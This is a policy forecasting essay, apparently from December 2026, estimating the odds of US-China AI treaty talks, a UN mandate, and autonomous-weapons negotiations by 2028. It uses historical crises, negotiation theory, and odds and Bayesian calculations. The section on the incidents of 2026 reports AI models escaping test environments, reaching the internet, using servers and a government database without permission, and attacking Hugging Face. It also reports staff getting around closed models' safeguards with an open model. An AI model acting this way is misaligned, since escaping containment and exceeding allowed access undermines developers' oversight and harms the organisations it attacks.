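Some leaders of AI companies are asking for international rules that their own companies would have to follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules in September. He also said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. OpenAI's chief scientist had already called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies shared safety standards, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Anthropic said in June that slowing down would probably be good, but that a pause would be extremely difficult to enforce.

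Other executives disagree. Roytburg reports that Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes openly available models, told the Security Council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not joined the call for rules either.

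Commercial interests explain part of this split. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and can afford extensive testing that smaller rivals can't, so a treaty that required such testing might protect their position. Restrictions on releasing open models would hurt Hugging Face. Thorbecke, by contrast, is sceptical because the leaders who warn of disaster keep racing to build the technology.

In Putnam's terms, the companies' cooperation is an informal kind of ratification, since inspectors would need access to their data centres and records. Support from leading laboratories makes talks a little more likely because it weakens the argument that limits would ruin the industry. But companies can get much of what they want from voluntary standards, and their leaders have not made any of their actions conditional on a binding treaty with China. A joint request for a specific agreement from most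 of the large developers, including Meta and Nvidia, would be stronger evidence.

### Beijing

Xi has called for human control of AI more consistently than Trump has, but with conditions. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Both objections are aimed at American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit.

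Before the talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned more bluntly that discussions of AI safety could become another way to contain China's technological rise. Limits on training would be especially suspect while American models are ahead, since such limits might preserve that lead.

China's history strengthens the suspicion. Balakrishnan told an audience in New York that China missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties as a result. He thinks China is determined not to miss the AI revolution, Garekar reports. Chinese leaders would find it hard to defend any agreement that looked like another unequal treaty.

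The same fear helps explain China's support for UN oversight. At the UN, China can seek backing from developing countries that also resent technology restrictions, whereas in talks with Washington alone it would face demands from a stronger AI power. China's votes for UN work on AI are therefore better evidence about the prospects for UN talks than for US-China talks. They don't show whether Beijing would let foreigners monitor its largest training runs.

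There is some evidence that concern about AI safety in China goes beyond speeches. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. The researchers could become the kind of influential minority that Putnam describes, although they would need much more than published papers to influence Xi.

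Thorbecke argues that safety talks should stay separate from trade, so that neither side can use catastrophic risks as leverage. Separation may help talks last, but Putnam's account of the Bonn summit suggests that it could also make them harder to start, because a deal covering several issues lets each leader offer people at home something they already want. Xi could offer relaxed chip controls, but these would expose Trump to the charge that he had helped China catch up.

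Outsiders can see very little of how Beijing would decide. China has no contested elections or open votes on foreign policy, and the committee that ratifies treaties rarely defies the leadership. Bargaining probably takes place among party bodies, ministries, the armed forces and large companies, and foreigners learn about it mostly from official statements and state media. Informal meetings help somewhat, and since 2023 Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen discussions among outside experts or officials acting in a private capacity. But participants may not know what Xi wants, or may not be free to say.

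Suppose Washington has a 12% chance of offering talks on binding limits or monitoring in time, and Beijing's chance of accepting is somewhere between 40% and 80%. The chance of talks by this route is then between about 5% and 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out talks that China proposes first. They suggest that uncertainty about Beijing's response could change a forecast by a factor of two, but that the forecast stays low as long as an American offer is unlikely.

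Domestic politics is a reason to favour the lower end of the 10% to 20% range implied by the Metaculus crowd's treaty forecast. The US president opposes limits and will probably be in office throughout the forecast period, and Beijing suspects that limits are a trap. The main reason not to go much lower is that both leaders could reverse course quickly and bring most of their own side with them.

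### Other capitals

Smaller states have reason to want a treaty because AI developed elsewhere can harm them and they have little influence over the governments and companies developing it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, terrorists or other rogue actors using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and severe political and economic disruption. A treaty would give Singapore a say in rules that the United States and China might otherwise write without it or not write at all.

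Balakrishnan thinks it is too late for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for leading companies. He compared safeguards to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast without crashing. This argument suits a trading country that wants to use AI widely, and it should appeal to governments that fear losing its benefits.

Politicians in such countries also risk less at home when they propose strict rules. Few of these countries have companies that train leading models, so the rules would mostly burden foreign firms. Their win-sets are therefore fairly large, and their foreign ministries can sponsor a resolution without facing strong opposition in parliament. The larger risk is abroad, since a government that depends on Washington for trade or security may not want to lead a campaign that Trump has already denounced.

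These states can start official discussions without the two leading powers. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). Smaller states also had a forum in New York in May 2025, when at least 96 countries took part in UN consultations on autonomous weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support*, 2025). The consultations were partly meant to include delegations that had no place in the expert talks in Geneva.

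Both meetings were easy to arrange because they committed nobody to a text. A mandate would be harder to win, but the General Assembly could adopt one by the same kind of vote. The Assembly has two more autumn sessions before the end of 2028. If Singapore has not circulated a draft by late 2027, supporters will have only one session left, and the forecast for the UN question should fall.

Smaller states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, which could require members to test advanced models before allowing their use. American companies might comply to keep their customers in those countries, but the treaty could not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the United States or China. The answers to the UN and weapons questions will depend largely on whether governments think such a treaty is worth having.

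## Events that could trigger negotiations

People who doubt that governments will negotiate over AI in normal times often expect them to do so after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues more cautiously that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. If so, the likelihood of treaty talks depends mostly on the likelihood of such a crisis.

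History only partly supports the claim. Of the sixteen past proposals used to calculate the base rate, twelve led to talks, and only the pandemic talks clearly followed from a single emergency. The chemical weapons talks are an arguable case, because Iraq was using such weapons against Iran when the talks opened in 1984. Talks on the ozone layer, biological weapons and plastics all opened within fifteen months of a formal proposal, without any emergency. A crisis can also delay talks. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce strategic arms talks in August 1968 when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until November 1969.

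### Ripeness and alarm

Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that the parties to a conflict start negotiating only if both believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that is painful for each side and that neither can escape by escalating. Both must also see a way out, which means sensing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it, even if neither has a specific solution in mind.

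Zartman developed the theory mainly by studying wars. In the 1980s the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Angola and Namibia. Heavy fighting in late 1987 and early 1988 ended in a draw, and Crocker later said the situation "ripened" during this period.

A catastrophe helps, because it gives the parties a deadline or shows them how much worse things could get, but the theory does not require one. White and black leaders in South Africa negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they feared a future disaster, not because of the casualties at the time. If leaders do not believe they are stuck, the moment is not ripe, even if outsiders see strong evidence that they are.

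In game theory terms, a ripening conflict changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Suppose each government in an AI race gives a score of 4 to racing alone, 3 to both holding back, 2 to both racing, and 1 to holding back while its rival races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Now suppose an accident convinces both governments that an unrestrained race could ruin them, so the score for both racing falls from 2 to 0. A government that expects its rival to race now does better by holding back, because 1 beats 0. Both have a new reason to talk, although each would still prefer that the other hold back alone and may wait to see whether that happens.

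Zartman considers ripeness necessary for negotiations but not sufficient, since leaders can let the moment pass. He limits the claim to talks in which the parties genuinely seek a joint outcome, and accepts that governments sometimes negotiate to gain time or satisfy outsiders. Such talks can still count as serious under a test based on governments' public actions. The lack of a ripe moment should therefore lower the estimated probability of formal talks, but not to zero.

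The trigger in Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments* is alarm rather than deadlock. The alarm could come from an AI failure or a popular book, for example, and it could be sudden or build up over years. Guest gives three reasons why alarmed governments might still do too little: strong measures may be too hard to arrange in time, leaders may decide that AI's benefits are worth the risks, and rivals may fail to reach a bargain because neither can trust the other to keep it.

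Governments can therefore be alarmed even when the situation isn't ripe for negotiation. A frightened government that still expects to win may race harder, and one that doubts its rival will compromise sees no negotiated way out. But Guest's "risk awareness moment" is also a stricter condition than some negotiations need, because he defines it by whether extreme measures become possible. The United States and China could negotiate a duty to declare large training runs without either government considering such measures. A risk awareness moment would make a yes on the US-China question more likely, but it isn't a precondition.

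### Four crises and the agreements that followed

| Crisis | What already existed | Time from crisis to agreement | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Test-ban talks since 1958 and a draft partial ban from August 1962 | 9 months | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | 5 months | Notify other countries of accidents, and rules for emergency help |
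| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | A framework convention and a decision to negotiate a protocol, both from March 1985 | 28 months | Halve consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs by 1999 |
| Covid-19, January 2020 | International health regulations, but no draft of a new treaty | 64 months | Duties on prevention and preparedness, with the hardest issue left to an annex |

The Cuban missile crisis shows the clearest link between a crisis and a treaty. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a nuclear test ban. Negotiations on a ban had already been under way for four years, but the crisis made both leaders readier to accept a partial one. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban two months earlier. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. Because the treaty allowed underground testing,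 the United States was able to carry out more tests after signing it than it had before.

The Chernobyl accident started negotiations. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident two days later, only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Negotiators met in Vienna in July. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. They could work this fast because much of the substance was already in the voluntary guidelines they had settled for after the smaller accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. After Chernobyl, they agreed to make similar provisions binding. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

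The Montreal Protocol imposed the heaviest economic costs of the four agreements. Governments called for talks on it two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole, although people often describe the protocol as a response to the hole. The talks opened in December 1986, and when governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Public alarm probably helped, as did DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which had endorsed international limits in 1986.

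Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the four crises, and it had the slowest diplomatic result. Governments first closed their borders and restricted exports of masks and vaccines. They agreed to negotiate 22 months after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, and adopted the pandemic agreement only in May 2025. The agreement gives the organisation no power to order lockdowns. Governments left the hardest issue, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for an annex that they had to finish before any country could sign.

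The scale of a disaster is a poor guide to how fast governments respond. Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first months and Covid-19 killed millions. The speed of the response depended more on whether governments already had a text ready and how little it required of them. Only Chernobyl and Covid-19 led governments to open new negotiations, and neither set of talks involved leading powers giving up an important capability. None of the four cases involved a shock that led to talks on the kind of limits the US-China question is about.

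Even this record overstates how often crises lead to treaties, because people remember these crises partly for the agreements that followed. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, led to stricter international banking standards but not to a treaty.

The four cases also show how little time is left. At Chernobyl's pace, a shock as late as early October 2028 could still lead to talks by the end of that year. At the pace of the pandemic agreement, a UN body would adopt a mandate in time only if the shock came by about 1 March 2027. The US-China question requires a first negotiating session, so the shock would have to come by 6 December 2026. Guest's expectation that alarmed governments would start negotiating within months is plausible only if someone has already done the preparatory work for talks.

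### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems escaped their developers' control in 2026, though none caused a disaster. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that in March developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models using an outside server without permission. In early April, an Anthropic model reached the internet while the company was still testing it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the OpenAI incident a "warning shot", although its immediate consequences were limited.

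In September, Amodei and Altman both announced that they were slowing development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents.

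#### What came after, and what officials said about it

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before the July incident, so the incident can't have started those talks, though it may have changed what they covered. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that delegations at the Beijing summit were working on a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

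Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and on the day OpenAI's pause began. The pause probably did not prompt the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report from earlier that month that American officials already planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. The autumn's cyberattacks are an even less likely cause, since most of the reported rise came after the proposal.

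Officials have said little about why they acted. When Bessent announced the proposal, he spoke of "common threats" and of more transparency between the two leading AI powers, but he named no incident in the remarks quoted in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. China's official account mentioned AI-related issues without addressing the proposal.

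Bessent was more specific in an interview that Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He said the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats. But the only incident he linked to Beijing's attitude was a data leak, in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He said it had helped make the Chinese realise "that this is a very powerful technology". This is the year's clearest official statement linking an incident to a government's attitude, but it is an American's account of Chinese thinking.

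Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) draws a stronger connection, saying that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. This is plausible given the timing and the mention of uncontrolled agents. The incidents probably made AI more prominent at the summit and an alert system easier to propose, but no official has publicly cited them as a reason to negotiate limits.

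The diplomacy that followed in November was less closely connected to the incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to oversight than a hotline, but it would not oblige either country to use the methods. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The presidents' understanding on military AI also had no stated link to the incidents. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work.

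### Has a risk awareness moment occurred?

Policymakers in both countries are probably not willing to take extreme measures, by which Guest means steps such as national regulation or international agreements that people would see as very burdensome, costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Trump administration has not come close to accepting such a burden for the sake of safety. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent said that the government's reviews of new models were still voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He described the administration's aim as "safe acceleration".

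The executives are better candidates, because Amodei and Altman accepted slowdowns that could cost their companies a great deal. Guest points out that different measures depend on different audiences. Alarm in the laboratories may be enough for a voluntary pause, but only governments can negotiate a treaty.

The evidence from Beijing is thinner. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as somewhat open to setting boundaries, and says the September summit was the first time he and Trump had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Brown reports that the danger China's spy chief emphasised that month was AI-driven information warfare against the government. A state that fears this will want tighter control of what AI systems tell its citizens, which it can impose without a treaty.

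A reasonable estimate is a 5% chance that the moment has already come among the Americans who would decide on talks, and 15% among their Chinese counterparts, whose discussions outsiders can't see. The 2023 estimates of 44% and over 50% look much too high in hindsight, but they may have been defensible because the concept is about what has become possible, which nobody can observe directly.

The situation doesn't look ripe in Zartman's sense either. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Bessent said in November that China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. Leaders who expect to win, or to extend their lead, do not see a stalemate. Both governments did see unexplained incidents as a shared danger that they could easily reduce, so the moment was ripe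 in September for a hotline, though not for limits.

### How a shock could make talks less likely

A disaster could speed up the AI race. Bessent has already argued that American laboratories should stay ahead, citing cyberattacks that used Chinese models. Even when he announced his company's slowdown, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. A government can also seek an agreement while building up its strength. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders signed the test ban and then expanded their missile forces for years.

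Governments can impose national controls faster than they can negotiate international ones, as they did when Covid-19 spread. After a serious AI accident, the US government could license AI laboratories or tighten chip export controls without consulting other governments. Tighter export controls would probably make talks with China harder. Limits on American companies could make talks easier later, because the administration would give up less by accepting the same limits in a treaty and would have a reason to want China to match them. But those talks might well not begin until after 2028.

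The most likely diplomatic result of a moderate shock is a better way to share warnings. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the first Chernobyl convention dealt with notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. Frightened rivals can agree on warnings quickly because neither side has to give anything up, but afterwards they may feel less pressure to do more. A binding duty to report AI accidents would not count for the US-China question, though a UN mandate to negotiate one could count for the UN question if it covered AI across many uses.

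People may also disagree about what an event means. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a warning that might once have united a country can now be "reframed, dismissed, or drowned in noise". After the July attack, for example, the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face gave the Security Council conflicting advice, as Roytburg reports, and each recommendation suited the company's business.

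### What kind of event would start treaty talks

An event is more likely to lead to talks if it harms both countries and neither can easily blame the other. An attack by terrorists using openly available models would fit, as would an accident that spread through computer networks in both countries. If investigators traced an attack on American hospitals to a Chinese laboratory, the United States would be more likely to respond first with sanctions.

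An incident's cause also has to be something governments could write a rule to prevent. The July incident exposed weak containment during testing, so a duty to declare large training runs would not have prevented it. An accident during an undisclosed training run would be a much stronger argument for that duty, and for letting the other side check compliance.

Someone must have a suitable text ready when a shock occurs. Scher and colleagues have published a complete treaty, but it asks for far more than the US or Chinese government is considering, and no government has proposed a short agreement on declarations or testing. If the US-China dialogue produced shared testing methods, negotiators could build on them after a shock, as negotiators did with the voluntary nuclear guidelines in 1986. A commenter on another forum essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, similarly suggests thinking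 of such events as windows of opportunity that people can prepare for, instead of hoping for disasters.

The danger has to seem likely to return, or leaders will lose interest before negotiators meet. It should also be hard for one government to reduce alone. If each government believes it can protect itself with better cyber defences, it has little need of the other's promises.

Leaders' statements in the first weeks after an event are the best early evidence of whether it will lead to negotiations. Kennedy connected the Cuban missile crisis to a test ban on the day the crisis ended. If Trump or Xi cited an AI accident as the reason for a binding agreement and told officials to start work on one, the forecast for the US-China question should rise sharply, even if few people had died. A far deadlier event should raise it much less if both leaders responded by promising to win the AI race.

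## Combining the evidence into an estimate and keeping it current

Reasonable estimates as of December 2026 are about 12% for the US-China question, 10% for the UN question and 17% for the weapons question. Each is a historical rate adjusted for reasons specific to AI. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, so readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

### Adjusting the historical rates

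The adjustments multiply odds instead of probabilities, because doubling a probability of 60% would give an impossible 120%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80). Doubling those odds gives 0.50, which is a 33% chance.

| Input (all judgements) | US-China question, if no major shock occurs | UN question | Weapons question |
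|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| A mandate is enough for a yes | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Security incentives | × 1.2 | × 1 | × 1.2 |
| Politics | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Steps already taken | × 1.4 | × 1.3 | × 2.5 |
| Shocks | × 0.7 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Result | 4% | 10% | 17% |

In the US-China column, 7% is odds of 0.075, and

0.075 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.044,

which is a chance of about 4%.

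#### The US-China question without a shock

The 7% is the rate for past proposals that required leading powers to limit themselves. Security incentives raise the estimate slightly, because a duty to declare large training runs would count and would require less of governments than most of those proposals did. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, but this cancels only part of the increase, because governments have often opened talks before working out how to verify an agreement.

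Trump's opposition to limits on AI halves the odds, since he will probably be president for the whole period. The cut is no larger because he could quickly change his mind and bring his party with him.

The dialogue, the incident channel and a fourth Trump-Xi meeting in one year justify a modest increase. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Stable relations make talks easier to arrange, but neither government has proposed a text to discuss. The last multiplier is 0.7 because the historical rate covers years with crises, while this column assumes a future without one.

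#### The UN question

Singapore's framework convention is so far only a suggestion, so the estimate starts from the 11% rate that accounts for similar suggestions now forgotten. That rate is based on the time until a first negotiating session. The UN question requires only a mandate, which comes earlier, so the rate is multiplied by 1.2. There is no adjustment for security incentives because the past conventions used to calculate the rate also began with general aims and left the hard obligations for later.

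The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN's general debate in September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Together, this interest and the declaration led by Finland and Norway raise the odds of serious negotiations by 30%. The increase would be larger if any government had circulated a draft resolution on a treaty.

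The politics are less promising. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The General Assembly could outvote the United States, but the governments that want a bigger UN role and those that want binding rules do not yet form a single coalition. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 on 25 November, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The European Union objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun, and Norway voted against the draft.

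That draft did not propose a treaty, and some of the objections were procedural. Even so, the result suggests that a majority for a treaty mandate would be hard to assemble. The 79 votes were 58% of those cast for or against, which would not have been enough if the Assembly had required a two-thirds majority, as it can for important questions.

#### The weapons question

States first proposed rules on autonomous weapons in 2013, and proposals that old have had about a 5% chance of reaching talks within two years. Steps already taken raise the odds more for this question than for the others. Experts have started work on a text, and 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, by a campaign group's count. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions also left the consensus forum where autonomous weapons are now discussed, within months of failing to win a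 mandate there.

If the November decision had not given the experts until 2028, the multiplier would be about 4 instead of 2.5, and the estimate would be 25%. Hesitant governments can now say that they want to see the experts' text first. Security incentives raise the odds a little because some supporters would value a legal standard even without inspections. Politics has no net effect because, although most supporting governments face little opposition at home, several won't join a process that excludes the military powers.

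Estimating each route separately is a useful check. Plausible estimates are 2% for a mandate or binding protocol in the CCW, 10% for a General Assembly mandate, and 6% for a group of at least 40 states. These add up to 18%, or about 17% after allowing for the chance that more than one happens. The CCW figure is low because the United States and Russia would both have to reverse their positions, probably at a single meeting near the end of 2028.

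#### Using each fact once

It would be easy to count some facts twice. China's refusal to join three-way nuclear talks is already in the 7% starting rate, so it is not a reason to cut the political multiplier further. Trump's hostility to limits counts only under politics. The incident channel counts as a step already taken, so it should not also count as proof that shocks lead to negotiations. The estimate excludes published forecasts because the forecasters had probably considered the same facts.

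### Splitting the forecast by whether a shock occurs

The US-China question needs one more stage, because a major shock could change what both governments are willing to discuss. Suppose a major trigger is an accident or attack, outside war, in which AI plays a central part and which kills at least ten people or does at least $10 billion in damage. The estimate then has three inputs:

- **Chance of a major trigger by the end of 2028:** 40%.
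- **Chance of talks by the deadline if one occurs:** 25%.
- **Chance of talks if none occurs:** 4%.

The total is

(0.40 × 0.25) + (0.60 × 0.04) = 0.10 + 0.024 = 0.124,

or about 12%.

The 40% starts from the experts surveyed in mid-2026, whose answers imply about a 3% chance each year of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Smaller disasters are more common, perhaps four times as common at this lower threshold. Doubling the rate again allows for rapid AI progress and for the number of escapes and intrusions in 2026. One of these came to light on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. None of the year's known incidents clearly met the threshold. The resulting rate of 24% a year gives

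1 − exp(−0.24 × 2.07) = 0.39,

or roughly 40%.

The 25% depends on whether a shock comes early enough and how both governments respond. If they need at least six months after a shock to hold a first session, the shock has to come in the first 19 of the 25 remaining months. The chance of that is 76% if every month is equally likely. Given enough time, perhaps one shock in three would lead both governments to negotiate binding limits or oversight, while the other two would lead to a better hotline, national controls or mutual blame. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.33 gives 25%.

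An estimate of one in three is high compared with the record of past crises, none of which started new talks on limiting the leading powers' own capabilities. It is defensible because a modest duty to declare training runs would be enough for the question to resolve yes, and because the two leaders already meet often. The estimate should be higher for a shock that harms both countries, has a cause governments can regulate, and comes when a suitable text is ready.

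Treating shocks separately doubles the forecast from the adjusted historical rate of about 6%. The increase depends on the belief that serious AI incidents are more likely in the next two years than comparable crises were in most past arms control efforts. A forecaster who doubts this should stay closer to 6%.

### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
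|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major trigger | 15% | 7% | 60% | 17% |
| Chance of talks if one occurs | 8% | 6% | 45% | 20% |
| Chance of talks if none occurs | 2% | 11% | 8% | 15% |

The chance of talks after a trigger matters most, since varying it within a plausible range moves the forecast by 14 or 15 percentage points. It also has the least evidence behind it. The chance of talks without a trigger, which has the best historical support, moves the forecast by less than four points. More research on old treaties would therefore improve the estimate less than learning what officials in Washington and Beijing would do in the month after a disaster.

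Setting all three inputs to their low values gives 3%, and setting them all to their high values gives 30%. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 5% to 20% is a more sensible range.

A forecaster who defines a trigger more strictly has to lower the chance of one and raise the chance of talks afterwards. If only events that killed hundreds of people counted, the first might be 15% and the second 40%. Some smaller shocks would then fall into the "no trigger" group and raise its 4% chance of talks a little.

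The other two estimates are just as uncertain. The UN estimate would be 18% if politics were no obstacle and 5% if politics were twice as serious an obstacle. The autonomous weapons estimate would be 8% if we ignored the steps already taken and 29% if we doubled their weight.

Adding the three main estimates gives 39%, but this is not the chance of at least one yes. If the questions were independent, that chance would be

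1 − (0.88 × 0.90 × 0.83) = 0.34.

One shock could lead to both a UN mandate and US-China talks, so the chance of at least one happening is lower than it would be if they were independent. About 30% is a better estimate.

### Comparison with existing forecasts

The 12% estimate for talks is near the bottom of the 10% to 20% range implied by the Metaculus crowd's treaty forecast of June 2026. It is below the middle of that range mostly because six months have passed and Trump has publicly rejected international control of AI more than once in that time. If a quarter of talks led to a signed treaty before 2030, a 12% chance of talks would imply a 3% chance of a treaty, compared with the crowd's 5%.

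A larger Metaculus group gave only a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI before 2029. That looks pessimistic next to the 12% estimate, because the 9% includes non-binding agreements. But it excludes talks about oversight without limits, which count towards the 12%, and most talks that opened in 2027 or 2028 would not have finished before 2029. Someone who trusts the larger group could still reasonably lower the estimate to 9% or 10%.

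Guest's 40% is the figure most likely to confuse readers, because it assumes alarm in both countries and a determined campaign. The closest comparison is the 25% chance of talks after a trigger, which is lower because many triggers would not cause that much alarm and because Guest set no deadline.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should move a forecast. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence would be if talks were coming, and how likely if they were not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

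Suppose Washington and Beijing set up a working group to prepare options for a binding agreement on declaring large training runs. Imagine 100 possible futures, of which 12 include talks by the deadline. If such a group would appear in half of those 12 futures, but in only a tenth of the other 88, it appears in 6 futures with talks and 8.8 without. The chance of talks is now

6 ÷ (6 + 8.8) = 0.41.

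The evidence is five times as likely if talks are coming as if they aren't, so it raises the forecast from 12% to about 41%. The forecast stays below 50%, lower than many people would expect after such dramatic news, because talks were unlikely to begin with and working groups often lead nowhere.

Related pieces of news are easy to double-count. If a Chinese spokesman confirmed the working group a day later, multiplying by five again would raise the forecast to 77%, even though the confirmation added almost no new information. To avoid this, a forecaster should ask how surprising each item would be to someone who already knew about the others.

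A trigger requires a different update because the split already includes an estimate for that case. If one occurs, the new forecast should start from that estimate, 25%, and be adjusted for the date. A trigger in January 2027 would justify about 33%, because it would leave plenty of time for negotiations to begin. One in September 2028 would justify only a few per cent unless both leaders called for negotiations at once.

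The forecasts should also fall when nothing happens. If 2027 ends without a trigger or any other sign of talks, the US-China forecast should fall to about 6%, because half the time will have passed. The UN forecast should fall in steps rather than steadily, because the General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions in the last months of the year. If an Assembly session closes in December 2027 without a draft mandate, the UN forecast would fall from 10% to about 5%.

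### Signs to watch, from weak to strong

The likelihood ratios in the next table are judgements, and each assumes that none of the other signs has appeared.

| Sign for the US-China question | Likelihood ratio | 12% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A leader says that AI must stay under human control | 1.1 | 13% |
| Another round of the AI dialogue takes place on schedule | 1.2 | 14% |
| Both governments publish shared principles on AI safety | 1.3 | 15% |
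| Government experts from both countries jointly test ways to monitor chips | 2 | 21% |
| One government offers to declare large training runs if the other does too | 2.5 | 25% |
| Both set up a group to prepare options for a binding agreement | 5 | 41% |
| Both leaders announce that they want a binding text on advanced AI | 20 | 73% |
| Both governments name negotiators and a date for the first session | 60 | 89% |

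Weak signs get much more press coverage than their ratios justify. For example, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Even a published list of guardrails would belong with shared principles, near the top of the table. The forecast should stay below 100% even after governments name negotiators, because relations can worsen before the first meeting.

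For the UN question, the sign to look for is a draft resolution that would create a negotiating committee and has sponsors from several regions. Such a draft might be four times as likely to appear if a mandate were coming as if one were not, which would raise a 10% estimate to 31%. Sponsorship by both the EU and a large group of developing countries would be even stronger evidence, because many of them took opposite sides in November's vote.

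Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would need a place to negotiate outside the CCW. If a government offered to host a treaty conference and named a date, the estimate would rise from 17% to about 60%. Campaigners' predictions that states will leave the CCW are much weaker evidence.

### Calendar to the end of 2028

| Date | Event | What would change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Any mention of a text on advanced AI |
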